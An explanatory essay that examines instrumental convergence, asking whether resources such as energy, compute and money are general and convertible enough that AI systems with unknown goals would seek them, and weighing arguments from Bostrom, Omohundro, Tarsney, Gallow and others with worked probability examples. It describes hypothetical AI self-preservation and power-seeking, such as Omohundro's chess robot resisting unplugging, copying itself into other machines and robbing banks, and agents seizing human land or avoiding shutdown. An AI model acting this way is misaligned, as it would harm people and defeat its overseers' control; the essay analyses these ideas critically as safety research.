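# The generality and interchangeability of resources in arguments about AI goals

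## The claim that resources serve almost any goal

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same means. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps achieve another goal, as when a person saves money to buy a house. Researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) use the thesis to predict how a very capable AI system would behave when nobody knows its final goals. One of their main predictions is that it would gather resources such as energy, raw materials, computing power and money. This prediction assumes that these resources are useful for almost any goal and that an agent can turn one into another.

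In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named the instrumental convergence thesis. He first argued that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay or calculating digits of pi. A machine's intelligence therefore doesn't reveal its goals. We might predict them from its designers' intentions, if the designers managed to build those in, or from a human brain, if engineers had copied the machine from one. For other cases, Bostrom proposed looking at instrumental values, which are things an agent wants as means to its final goals. He called some of these convergent because achieving them would make an agent more likely to reach its final goal, whatever that goal was in most cases and in many different circumstances. He inferred that many intelligent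 agents would probably pursue them. His candidates were survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

### Omohundro's chess robot

Some years earlier, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made the case about resources in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), which was published in conference proceedings in February 2008. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His basic resources are space, time, matter and free energy, which is the part of a system's energy that can do work, given its surroundings. He reasoned that all computation and physical action require these four, and that "almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources". *Instrumental convergence*, an entry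 in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, quotes that sentence as its central example.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk he gave in March 2008, described what a robot that wants only to play chess would do if it were powerful enough. It would resist being unplugged, because it can't play without electricity. It would break into other machines to copy itself. It would also take resources, because they would let it play more or better chess, and nothing in its goal would give it a reason to care who got hurt. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, explained that the robot would want computing power to run its algorithms and money for chess books and tutors, which would give it a motive to rob banks. It would also prefer to get resources early, so that it could use them for longer and keep others from getting them first.

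Ordinary chess programs don't try to acquire resources. A chess engine searches future board positions and has no model of banks or power cables, and unlimited hardware would only let it search further. Omohundro's robot has to be a general reasoner whose goal happens to be playing chess. As Arbital notes, it must also understand that it is a program and that it tends to achieve more when it runs on more hardware.

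There is a gap between the two halves of Omohundro's claim. That every action uses some matter and energy is physics. That more of them is better for almost any goal is a further thesis, since a goal might need a little and no more. Arbital supplies a condition that would close the gap. Let expected utility be how well a plan's possible outcomes satisfy the agent's goal, averaged by their probability. An agent will want every joule of energy it can get if, for every plan A, there is a plan B that uses one more joule and has higher expected utility:

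E[U | B] > E[U | A]

Making paperclips and making diamonds both easily meet the condition. Keeping a single button pressed for as long as possible also meets it, though less obviously, because the mass-energy of one more star would allow stronger fortifications and more repairs, which might raise the chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999. Arbital exempts an agent whose goals include a penalty on its own impact and whose tasks can be finished within a bounded region and with bounded effort. For all other agents, whether real plans meet the condition depends on what it takes to obtain and use the extra joule.

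### Bostrom's reliance on mature technology

Bostrom argues that a resource's value depends on the uses an agent can put it to, which depend in turn on the agent's technology. Given "mature technology", he writes, time, space, matter and other forms of free energy "could be processed to serve almost any goal". An agent could convert them into living things, computers that run its mind faster and for longer, or simulated civilisations. It could also build backups and perimeter defences. Such projects could easily consume more than one planet. Bostrom therefore rejects the conclusion that a superintelligence with no society around it would stop once it had enough hardware to run its own mind, and perhaps some virtual reality, even though people accumulate far more than their biological needs require largely for social reasons such as status and influence.

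Mature technology also makes resources easier to acquire. Bostrom's example is the von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that repairs itself and builds copies of itself from materials it finds. An agent that can launch one successful probe can gradually settle a large part of the observable universe with no investment beyond that launch, provided nobody lives there already. Because the investment is so small, even a marginal benefit would justify it, and agents whose goals seem to need few resources could still gain one. An agent that cares only about its home planet could use distant stars to power computers that work out how best to run and defend the planet. An agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could keep checking that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, with steeply diminishing returns, for as long as no other action promised it more. Impatience would not necessarily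 stop the expansion either. If an agent discounts the future exponentially, resources it will collect in a hundred million years have a tiny present value, but the probe that will collect them also takes very little to launch now.

Much of the case for acquiring resources depends on advanced technology. Bostrom grants that agents may often find it not worth their while to invest in acquiring more resources if they can't do so inexpensively or can't convert generic physical resources into useful infrastructure. He grants the same for agents that face rivals of similar power, since a latecomer may find that others have already taken everything within reach. Nobody yet has a self-copying probe or a factory that can turn arbitrary matter into whatever its owner wants, so the first exception covers every agent that now exists where raw matter and starlight are concerned. Bostrom sets no threshold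 at which technology becomes mature, but he says that molecular nanotechnology, or some even more capable manufacturing technology, would probably serve an extremely wide range of goals.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model the same dependence mathematically. In their model, the actions an agent can take depend on the resources it holds. Technology is a resource that makes possible actions that use up some resources and produce others, so an agent could own a great deal of matter but be unable to do anything with it because it lacks the right technology.

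### Compute, money and influence

Later writers lengthened the list. Arbital adds computing resources. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, names money, material goods, computing power, infrastructure, energy, skilled labour and social influence, and leaves the list open. Many authors now group all of these under the heading of power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that Omohundro's and Bostrom's papers make little explicit use of the concept, but that resources, information and cognitive improvement are all plainly ways to increase an agent's power to achieve its goals.

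The additions differ in kind from the original four. Matter and free energy exist whether or not anybody wants them, and an agent alone in the universe could use them. Compute, the capacity to carry out computation, exists only once someone has built the hardware and supplied it with electricity, and the same is true of factories. Money and influence depend on other agents, because a banknote is worth what people will give for it and an instruction has force only if somebody follows it. Skilled labour is harder to classify. Today an AI system would mostly have to hire it, but a system that could do the work itself would get it by running more hardware.

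Omohundro and Carlsmith also give different grounds for the claim. Omohundro could appeal to physics, because nothing happens without matter and energy. Carlsmith's longer list includes money, which no law of physics makes useful, so he relies on observation. He argues that control over the things on his list does help with a very wide variety of objectives, and that a sufficiently sophisticated planner will take this into account when it would help with its own. He also writes that power is useful "almost by definition". That is true, but if power just means whatever helps an agent get what it wants, one still has to find out which things in the world amount to power, and for whom.

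Carlsmith's own example shows that a resource may be useful only in a particular setting. OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide and seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them. Neither team earned reward for touching the objects, but the hiders learned to move blocks and lock them in place to keep the seekers out of their room. The seekers learned to get in with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to take the ramp first and lock it inside. Ramps had become a resource for both teams, though the hiders gained only by keeping them from the seekers. The experiment is good evidence that agents can learn to control useful things without being rewarded for doing so, but not that those things are useful for almost any goal, since a ramp was worth having only in that space and that game.

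### The argument in steps

With the longer list in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. Certain things help an agent with almost any final goal.
2. An agent can make what it lacks out of what it has, or exchange what it has for it.
3. So an agent whose goals nobody knows has reason to acquire those things.
4. Humans hold the same things, or depend on them.

If all four are true, a powerful AI system with no hostility towards people could still come into conflict with them because both have a use for the same land or electricity.

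Critics have mostly disputed the next step, from having a reason to acting on it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates two claims that Bostrom's wording joins: that certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goals, and that a wide range of agents will therefore pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He adds that concluding that AI would permanently disempower humanity requires a much stronger claim about how far agents would go. His bank example assumes that money is useful, so he can accept premises 1 and 2 and still resist the conclusion. Tarsney, who is more sympathetic to the argument, also notes that it needs further premises to show that catastrophe would follow,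 including that developers would find it hard to be sure, before releasing a system, that they had trained the tendency out of it.

The physicist Frank Tipler has raised a different objection to premise 4, claiming that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will simply leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent that does not care what happens in the region humans occupy will strip that region as well as the others, unless doing so uses more resources than it yields. By their figures, a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and its biomass holds some 100 million joules of chemical energy on average. The agent in their model can also trade with humans, but does so only while trade brings in more than seizure would. Bostrom makes the underlying point in a footnote, where he writes that human beings might be threats, but "they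 certainly constitute physical resources". The reply is sound if premise 2 is. An agent gains from the energy in a forest only if it can turn wood into something it wants and get more from this than it uses up, and any resistance from the people who live there increases the resources it needs.

Suppose premise 1 held only in part. Free energy might help with almost any goal, while political influence, like the ramps, helped with only a few. We could then predict that an AI system would seek energy without knowing its goals, but we would need to learn more to predict whether it would seek political influence. Alternatively, a modest amount of each resource might help with almost any goal, while more than that helped with very few. Agents would still converge on acquiring resources, but most would stop early, which might leave room for people.

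A partial failure of premise 2 would also weaken premise 1, which depends on it. An AI system calculating digits of pi has no direct use for a warehouse of wheat, but the wheat is worth having if the system can sell it and buy electricity. The same is true of anything else that somebody will pay for, so nearly all resources are useful when conversion is quick and easy. When conversion is slow or wasteful, each resource has to be useful in itself, and fewer resources serve almost any goal. What an agent pursues then depends on what it wants and what it already has, whereas the argument was meant to hold regardless of either.

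It also matters whether the agent gets what it needs by trading or by making it. The chess robot that buys books and hires tutors needs booksellers, tutors and a currency they accept, so it has some reason to preserve all three. A superintelligence that can make whatever it needs out of matter and sunlight has no use for any of them.

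## What makes a resource general, convertible or fungible

A resource is general if having it improves an agent's prospects for almost any final goal. Convertibility is how quickly, and with how little loss, an agent can turn one resource into another. A resource is fungible if any unit of it can replace any other without loss. The argument that AI systems would seek resources whatever their goals explicitly assumes that resources are general and convertible. It also implicitly assumes fungibility wherever it involves simply having more of something. An extra joule of electricity is a clear addition because each joule does the same work as the next, but what an extra machine adds depends on which machine it is.

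Each property can occur without the others. A booklet of identical train tickets from Leeds to York is fungible, but it isn't general, because the tickets serve one purpose, or convertible, because the railway won't refund them. A cloakroom ticket is convertible, because it can be exchanged for a coat at once and without loss, but it is neither fungible nor general, because ticket 47 can be exchanged only for coat 47. The ability to read is general, because it helps with almost any goal, but it doesn't come in interchangeable units and nobody can trade it for something else. Someone who earns wages by reading still has the ability afterwards, so she has used it rather than converted it.

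Fungibility can rest on convention. *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 1-201* counts goods as fungible if any unit is equivalent to any other like unit by nature or trade custom, or if the parties have agreed to treat them as equivalent. Fungibility also doesn't imply that more is better. A passenger making one trip to York has no use for a tenth ticket, even though it is a perfect substitute for the first.

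### Resources as whatever makes more actions available

Benson-Tilsen and Soares define resources very broadly. Their model divides the universe into regions, each in some state. At every time step, the agent allocates its resources among the regions and picks an action for each. The resources it allocates to a region determine which actions it can take there, and its actions determine what resources it holds at the next step. A resource is therefore whatever makes more actions available, including energy, matter, machines, techniques and anything an agent needs before it can travel to another region.

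In the model, resources are a set of distinct items that need not be alike or able to substitute for one another. A key that opens only one door is a resource in this sense, as is a ticket to York. An agent can exchange one resource for another only if some action uses up the first and produces the second.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that resources are never detrimental, because they can only add to an agent's options. But they have positive value only if the agent's best strategy includes an action it couldn't take without them. Their theorem that an agent will strip a region it doesn't care about relies on the same condition. It assumes that the region's resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, so it can't establish whether those resources would be useful for almost any goal.

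In their toy universe, each region is a string of *m* positions, and each position holds a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and leaves an X. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to finish with as many 1s as possible, though it may give some regions more weight than others. If it gives one region no weight, and the other regions start with at least *m* zeros between them, it will burn everything in the unweighted region except perhaps one position. Energy is fungible here because a unit from any region can be used in the same way in every other. It is also general, but only because every agent in this universe wants 1s. Conversion is still imperfect, because energy can't turn an X back into a 0 or a 1.

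### Conversion and its losses

Resource theory, a branch of mathematics and physics, studies which resources an agent can turn into which others. *Resource convertibility and ordered commutative monoids* (2015) treats convertibility as the main characteristic of a resource. It examines whether one resource can be converted into another, whether a catalyst would help, and how many copies of the first it takes on average to produce one copy of the second. It does not assign each resource a single number for its value. Lead, for instance, is useful for making batteries but is also toxic, so whether it is an asset depends on what else the owner has and can do. Consistent numerical values for all resources exist only when the possible conversions meet very strong conditions.

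Krämer and del Rio (2016), in *Currencies in resource theories*, define what it takes for some resource to serve as a currency for others. Amounts of the currency must form an order, so that an agent can always turn a larger amount into a smaller one but never the reverse. The currency must also be universal for some target set of resources, meaning that enough of it will buy anything in the set and that anything in the set will sell for some amount of it, possibly zero. The cost of a resource A is then the least currency that buys it, and its yield is the most currency that it sells for. It follows that

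Cost(A) ≥ Yield(A)

An agent can't get more currency from selling A than it needs to buy A. Otherwise it could buy A, sell it and finish with more currency than it began with, which the ordering rules out. When the two amounts are equal and the agent can trade at that price, Krämer and del Rio call the currency tight for A. Most resource theories in quantum physics have no known currency that is tight for every resource.

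Suppose a machine costs 100 and resells for 60. Its owner can convert it into anything that costs less than 60, but loses 40 by doing so. Asset specificity, the value an asset loses when its owner moves it to the next best use, is a related idea in economics. The terms of a conversion can also depend on how much currency the agent already has. Krämer and del Rio mention the rich customer who gets a discount, and the buyer who overpays because the seller has no change for a large note. Their formalism records whether a conversion is possible but not how long it takes, although in practice an owner who must sell today usually gets less than one who can wait.

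Money is an everyday example of a currency, but it is never fully universal because it buys only what somebody is willing and able to sell. Within those limits, the yield of a specific resource measures how useful it is to an owner who has no direct use for it.

### Enlarging the set of lotteries

Whether something helps with "almost any goal" depends on how one counts goals. Tarsney uses decision theory to make the phrase precise. He represents an agent's situation as a tree with points where the agent chooses, points where chance determines what happens, and final outcomes at the ends of the branches. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at every choice it might face, and each strategy produces a lottery, which is a probability for each final outcome. He describes the agent's position at any moment as the set of lotteries it can still bring about, including those it could get by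 choosing at random between strategies. He counts an agent as powerful when this set is wide.

The agent has a utility between 0 and 1 for each outcome and picks the lottery with the highest expected utility. To model ignorance about its goals, Tarsney supposes that its utilities come from a random process that meets three conditions:

- Swapping the utilities of any two outcomes makes no difference to the probabilities.
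- The process gives some probability to every range of possible utilities, so it rules out no kind of goal in advance.
- The chance that all outcomes have the same utility is zero, since an agent indifferent between everything would have no goals.

He calls an agent with such utilities a random agent, and assumes that it picks at random when two options are equally good.

One way a position can be more powerful than another is by inclusion, which means it offers every lottery the other does and at least one more. According to Tarsney's Proposition 1, a random agent is then more likely than not to choose the more powerful position, but not certain to. The extra lotteries can't make the agent worse off, but one of them is the best available only for some utilities.

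Interiority is a stronger condition. The larger set must extend beyond the smaller one in every direction, so that the agent can start from any lottery in the smaller set, shift a little probability from any outcome to any other, and still have a lottery in the larger set. If this holds, then by Proposition 2 a random agent chooses the better position with probability 1, because it can improve on the best lottery in the smaller set by moving some probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

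Comparing sets of options by inclusion has a longer history in economics. Kreps's *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979) analyses people who choose a set of options now and one option from it later. If they behave as though unsure of their future tastes, they value a set at least as much as any of its subsets, and may strictly prefer two sets combined to either alone. In Kreps's theorem, the choosers are uncertain about their own tastes, whereas in Tarsney's framework the agent knows its goals and the person predicting its behaviour doesn't.

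Tarsney argues that survival and free information fit these definitions fairly well. An agent that survives can still do nothing, and one that learns something can still ignore it, so neither loses any options. All-purpose resources such as money, energy and compute would satisfy interiority if they made an agent better at achieving any goal, but he warns that this assumption involves "quite a bit of idealization". Real choices nearly always close off some options while opening others, so the options left by one choice will rarely include all those left by another. Tarsney also quotes the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's objection that defining power as an ability to pursue one's ends without any downside makes its usefulness tautological.

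### Two resources and three outcomes

Suppose an agent faces three possible outcomes and can give any one of them a probability of 0.5, leaving 0.25 for each of the others. Resource G would let it raise the probability of any one outcome to 0.6, leaving 0.2 for each of the others. Resource S would let it raise only outcome 1, to 0.9, leaving 0.05 for each of the others. The agent keeps its original options in either case, so the highest probability it can give each outcome is 0.6 with G, while with S it is 0.9 for outcome 1 and 0.5 for outcomes 2 and 3.

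| Position | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| With G | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| With S | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Resource G enlarges the starting set in every direction, while S enlarges it only towards outcome 1. Neither of the enlarged sets contains the other, so we can't rank G against S by inclusion or interiority. We have to assume a particular distribution of utilities to find out which resource more agents would prefer. Tarsney mentions the simplest, in which each utility is an independent draw from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, but leaves such calculations to future work.

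Let u1, u2 and u3 be the utilities of the three outcomes, T their sum and M the largest of them. The best expected utility an agent can get is

Start: 0.25T + 0.25M

With G: 0.2T + 0.4M

With S: the larger of 0.25T + 0.25M and 0.05T + 0.85u1

G improves on the start by 0.05(3M − T), which is positive unless all three utilities are equal. Every agent with a preference among the outcomes therefore gains from G, as Proposition 2 requires. An agent prefers S to G only if

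0.05T + 0.85u1 > 0.2T + 0.4M

Outcome 1 is the agent's favourite with probability 1/3. In that case, M = u1 and the inequality reduces to 2u1 > u2 + u3, which is always true, so every such agent prefers S.

If outcome 2 is the favourite, write a for u1/M and b for u3/M. The inequality becomes 14a > 11 + 3b. Both a and b are now independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so for a given b the inequality holds with probability 3(1 − b)/14, which averages 3/28 over all values of b. These are agents for whom outcome 1 is a close second. The calculation is the same if outcome 3 is the favourite. Altogether, the probability of preferring S is

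1/3 + (2/3 × 3/28) = 17/42

or about 40%. The other 25/42, about 60%, prefer G.

S shows how weak Proposition 1 can be. Compared with the start, S benefits only 17 agents in 39, or about 44%, and makes no difference to the rest. A random agent would still choose S over the start about 72% of the time, because agents with nothing to gain pick it half the time. So something can be convergent in Tarsney's weaker sense even if most agents have no use for it.

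Measuring power by an average gives a different ranking. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define an agent's power in a situation as the average value it could achieve from there across a range of possible goals, with some adjustments for the starting state and for time. In this example, the average is 0.600 for G and 0.618 for S. S has the higher average because it brings large gains to a minority of agents, even though most would rather have G. Turner and colleagues note that their measure is sensitive to the choice of distribution over goals.

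Suppose an agent could trade S for something that raised the probability of any outcome it chose to 0.55 and left 0.225 for each of the others. Every agent with a preference among the outcomes would then gain from having S, so S would be a general resource despite the loss in the trade. Agents would still split 60 to 40 between G and S, because those that had to trade S away would do better with G. If they could trade S for G without loss, no agent would prefer G, because S would offer everything G does and more.

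Even a fully general resource can be worth more to some agents than to others. To get G, an agent that values only one of the three outcomes would accept up to a 1 in 6 chance of an outcome it doesn't want. An agent that wants only to avoid one of the three would accept at most a 1 in 16 chance of that outcome.

### Incomplete rankings and near-absolute power

The difficulty of ranking G against S also arises in other cases. Tarsney proves in Proposition 5 that no ranking can compare every pair of positions and guarantee that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher of the two. His proof uses a pair of options that works for any number of outcomes. With three outcomes, one option is identical to G, and the other lets the agent eliminate one outcome and leaves each of the remaining two with a probability of 0.5. If an agent gives two outcomes a utility of 1 and the third 0,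 its expected utility is 1 from elimination and 0.8 from G. If it gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the others 0, its expected utility is 0.5 from elimination and 0.6 from G. A population made up almost entirely of either type can satisfy all three of Tarsney's conditions, so the conditions alone don't determine which option more agents would choose.

Tarsney describes the difference as one between agents that are easy to please, which want protection against a few bad outcomes, and agents that are hard to please, which want a better chance of a few good ones. This difference also determines whether most agents prefer G or S. Suppose each agent assigns utility 0 to one of the three outcomes, which is equally likely to be any of them, and utility 1 to the other two. Two thirds of these agents prefer S, because outcome 1 has utility 1 for them. If each agent instead assigns utility 1 to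 one outcome and 0 to the other two, two thirds prefer G.

Economists who tried to measure freedom of choice ran into a similar limit. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, ranks one set of options above another if it serves a person at least as well under every preference they might have, and better under at least one. When any preference is possible, this ranking reduces to inclusion (a set ranks above only the smaller sets it contains), so two sets that each contain something the other lacks can't be compared. If some options are better than others under every possible preference, more sets become comparable. Foster notes that Kenneth Arrow obtained a complete ranking by assigning probabilities to the preferences. *Preference for Flexibility and the Opportunities of Choice* shows that any complete ranking that respects inclusion is rational under some utilities and some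 beliefs about which options will remain available. Ranking resources that serve different goals therefore takes some information about which goals are likely.

Tarsney identifies a case in which the gaps matter much less. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and no agent that maximises expected utility can do better. It is an ideal, but an agent that could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would do almost as well. If G in the example were strengthened until it could raise the probability of any chosen outcome above 0.9, its set of lotteries would extend beyond S's in every direction, and every agent with a preference among the outcomes would choose G.

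Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence could predict a good deal about what an AI system would do if it had a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, unless the system expects to do very well without that power or would lose too much by seeking it. His framework leaves out the possibility that an agent is averse to seeking power as such. If future AI systems instead exist among many others of comparable strength, as people do now, even the most powerful will have no real chance of near-absolute power. Seeking more power would carry risks and rule out some things an agent might want, such as a quiet private life. We might then be able to predict little about what such systems would do from the fact that power is generally useful.

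## Whether agents with unknown goals would seek resources

The random agent in Tarsney's framework, whose goals come from a random process, compares positions it can have simply by choosing them. Outside such models, an agent must act to reach a better position, and acting takes time, uses up other resources and may fail. A resource could therefore be useful for almost any goal even if few agents had good reason to seek it.

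In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow distinguishes the claim that something would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent would pursue it, much as Thorstad does. He finds the first claim plausible for some of the things on Bostrom's list, but only the second would help us predict how a superintelligent agent is likely to behave. For example, being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he cares more about the time it would take, and he might well fail.

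Cost-free power is useful to everyone by definition, but so are cost-free birthday candles and a cost-free ability to dance the Macarena. Gallow remarks that nobody should conclude from this that superintelligent machines will use birthday candles and dance the Macarena. Assuming that something is cost-free guarantees that it is never a burden, which also removes any reason an agent might have not to acquire it.

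In his example, an agent's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. The agent has no need to develop advanced technology or hoard resources, and doing either would be irrational because it would keep you waiting longer.

Some people have suggested to Gallow that a superintelligence could acquire resources at so little cost that it would usually do so. He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes low costs is assuming something about the agent's desires. He is right that an agent's desires determine how much it minds spending time or energy, but the number of seconds or joules a task takes depends on the agent's abilities, whatever it wants. A more capable agent could therefore face lower costs across a wide range of goals, though an agent in a great hurry might still object to losing one second.

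### What random desires favour

Gallow tests the claim about pursuit by supposing that we know nothing about an agent's desires. He represents them as a number for each world, meaning each complete way that things might turn out, with higher numbers for worlds that satisfy the agent better. He counts desires as randomly sampled if our probabilities for these numbers meet three conditions:

- We expect the same average satisfaction, μ, from every world.
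- Our probabilities are symmetric around μ, so a world is as likely to exceed it by some amount as to fall short by that amount.
- Learning how much the agent likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much it likes the others.

By his Proposition 3, such an agent is then exactly as likely to prefer an act A to an act B as to prefer B to A. The reason is visible in the difference between their expected utilities, where D(W) is the agent's satisfaction with world W, and P(W | A) is the probability of that world if it does A:

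E[U | A] − E[U | B] = Σ [P(W | A) − P(W | B)] × [D(W) − μ]

Each term in the sum is as likely to be positive as negative, and the terms are independent, so the total is also as likely to be positive as negative. This holds even if A gains resources, for example by seizing a power station, and B does not.

When an agent has three or more acts to choose from, some can be more likely than others to have the highest expected utility. Gallow shows that if the utilities of worlds follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the agent is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Suppose two acts each lead to one world for certain, while a third leads to any of four worlds with equal probability. The agent picks each of the certain acts about 36% of the time and the uncertain one about 28%. The uncertain act's expected utility is an average over several worlds, so it is less likely to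 be very high. Gallow sees no reason to think that gathering resources generally leaves less to chance, and the results of new technology are often hard to predict.

A bias that looks closer to resource-seeking appears when an agent makes several choices in a row. For example, an agent might be offered a different one of ten prizes each day, and either take it and end the game or wait for the next. If the agent's desires for the prizes are random, the first is its favourite only one time in ten, so it turns down the first prize 90% of the time. All else equal, random desires therefore favour choices that lead to further choices.

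Gallow argues that this is still not a bias towards survival or resources. He imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a 1 in 6 chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Many more plans begin with Russian roulette than with the safe option, so an agent with random desires that settles on a whole plan at the start will probably play. An agent can also gain resources without facing more decisions, as when a fortune grows untouched in a bank, or face a hundred decisions while growing poorer, as when someone gives a fortune away in a hundred instalments. Gallow also finds that random desires often favour keeping one's present desires, but finds no general bias towards acquiring resources.

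### Complete plans and first steps

When Gallow posted a draft of the paper on the forum LessWrong, Jeremy Gillen objected that none of its models included anything like gathering resources. He argued that instrumental convergence is about putting oneself in a better position for later, which an agent with a single choice can't do. Gillen proposed a model in which an agent acts for a million steps in a world described by 1,000 numbers. Ordinary moves make small changes to those numbers, while other moves improve the agent's intelligence, technology or resources and so give it more control later. He expected most agents with random goals to make those improvements early.

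Gallow replied that an agent would still be equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans. More plans begin with a step that opens up choices, which he saw as a bias towards such steps, but those plans may also leave more to chance, which he saw as a bias against them. He said he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

Gillen then described a version in which neither bias applies, because everything is predictable and improving technology doesn't change the number of available moves. The improvement only makes each later change ten times as large, 0.1 instead of 0.01. A random agent may be equally likely to prefer a plan of a million small changes or a plan that improves technology once and then makes 999,999 larger changes. But almost all the best plans could still begin by improving technology. To predict an agent's behaviour, we need to know how often its best plan begins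 with that step.

This reply is logically sound. If nine out of ten plans begin by gathering wood and each plan is equally likely to be the best, 90% of agents will gather wood first, although no plan has an advantage over any other. Gallow can agree, since his prizes work the same way. But in Gillen's predictable version, improving technology leaves no more plans open than any other first move, so it needs some other advantage.

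A smaller model shows where the advantage could come from. An agent has ten moves on a long, straight road. On the first, it can go one metre east, go one metre west, stay put or fetch a bicycle. On each of the other nine, it can go east, go west or stay put, travelling ten metres at a time if it has the bicycle and one metre if it doesn't. Whichever first move it makes, there are 19,683 possible sequences for the remaining nine, and the outcome of every move is certain.

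How often the agent fetches the bicycle depends on what it cares about:

- If it values every complete sequence of moves independently, as in Gallow's model, it fetches the bicycle a quarter of the time, the same as any other first move.
- If it cares only about where it finishes but values each spot independently, the bicycle still has no advantage. It can reach 37 spots altogether, of which 16 require the bicycle and 18 require walking.
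- If it wants to finish as close as possible to a target that is equally likely to be anywhere within 100 metres, it does better with the bicycle whenever the target is more than 15 metres away, which is 85% of the time.

Convergence appears only in the last case, where the agent doesn't mind how it gets to its destination and values nearby spots similarly. That similarity violates Gallow's condition that learning how much an agent values some worlds tells us nothing about how much it values others. Two commenters in the same discussion called that condition unrealistic, because we should expect an agent to value similar worlds similarly. They have a good point, since an agent that wants paperclips will like a world with a million of them about as much as a world with a million and one. Gillen's own model can also drop the condition, because it draws utilities from a Gaussian process, a kind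 of random function that can give similar histories similar values.

Gallow lets agents care about how they act because he thinks we shouldn't rule out in advance that, for example, an agent calculating digits of pi might prefer not to take time away from its calculations to repurpose humanity's atoms. This assumption also explains why his results differ from Tarsney's, which favour a position that offers all the options another does and more. In Gallow's model, gathering a resource never leaves an agent with all its earlier options, because a world in which it gathered the resource differs from every world in which it didn't.

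Gillen's reply therefore refutes the inference from Proposition 3 to a lack of convergence, and shows that convergence is likely among agents that care about large changes in the state of the world. It doesn't show that most possible agents care about such changes. If every target lay within 10 metres, fetching the bicycle wouldn't help any agent finish closer to its target. An agent that also wanted to arrive quickly would cycle to a target 10 metres away, since fetching the bicycle and riding there takes two moves, but it would walk to a target one metre away. The milk errand is like the shorter trip.

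The reply also depends on the assumption that resources are general. In Gillen's model, better technology amplifies every kind of change the agent can make. A bicycle that could only go east would help with 42.5% of the targets instead of 85%, and many real resources likewise help with only some goals.

Counting options is unreliable for a related reason, which is that extra options matter to an agent only if they differ in ways it cares about. Turner and colleagues proved that when one action leads to more options than another, at least as many ways of reassigning an agent's rewards favour the first action as the second. They used this to argue that agents tend to avoid being shut down, since shutdown leaves a single option. Thorstad imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move between but never leave, and where it does only harmless things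 such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem favours going there. A sophisticated agent would presumably notice that these states are much alike and value them similarly, in which case we can't predict its choice from the number of options.

### What it takes to promote a goal

Even if we grant that some goals call for more resources, we still need to ask how much more an agent would have reason to acquire. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin reconstructs Bostrom's argument with this question in mind in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. The first premise is that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of its goals. The second is that acting to acquire extreme levels of physical resources promotes almost any goal a superintelligent agent might have. The conclusion is that almost any such agent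 has a reason to acquire extreme levels of physical resources.

Sharadin accepts the principle about reasons but disputes the claim about promotion. He grants that the claim is intuitively appealing, because resources have many uses and can be exchanged for one another. An agent with more energy than it needs can trade the surplus for jewels, and the jewels for whatever it does need. But he thinks a conclusion this worrying needs an account of what promoting a goal involves, and he considers two such accounts.

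On the probabilistic account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the agent more likely to achieve it. Sharadin shows that the obvious baselines for this comparison give wrong results, and proposes that an action promotes a goal only compared with a particular alternative. Suppose an academic will probably publish regularly and so has a 91% chance of tenure. Publishing occasionally would give him a 75% chance, and never publishing would give him a 0.1% chance. Compared with the original 91%, publishing occasionally counts as working against tenure, even though it is far better than never publishing.

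The claim about resources must then also say what acquiring them is being compared with. Sharadin agrees that acquiring extreme resources rather than none would promote almost any goal, but an agent seldom has only those two options. Acquiring extreme resources rather than moderate ones would be dangerous, but he denies that it would promote almost any goal. For example, a million dollars would serve him no better than one dollar if he wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner store right now, and great wealth would defeat the goal of belonging to the middle class.

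The objection works only if moderate resources are enough. Its force doesn't really come from comparing alternatives, since an agent choosing between a moderate and an extreme amount will compare them whatever "promote" means. For some modest goals, it is disputable whether moderate resources are enough. Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check them, for a tiny gain in certainty. The gum is a better example of a goal for which moderate resources are enough, because Sharadin wants it now and nothing he acquired later could help. Goals with a near deadline, and goals that rule out great wealth, are clear exceptions to the claim that more resources are always better.

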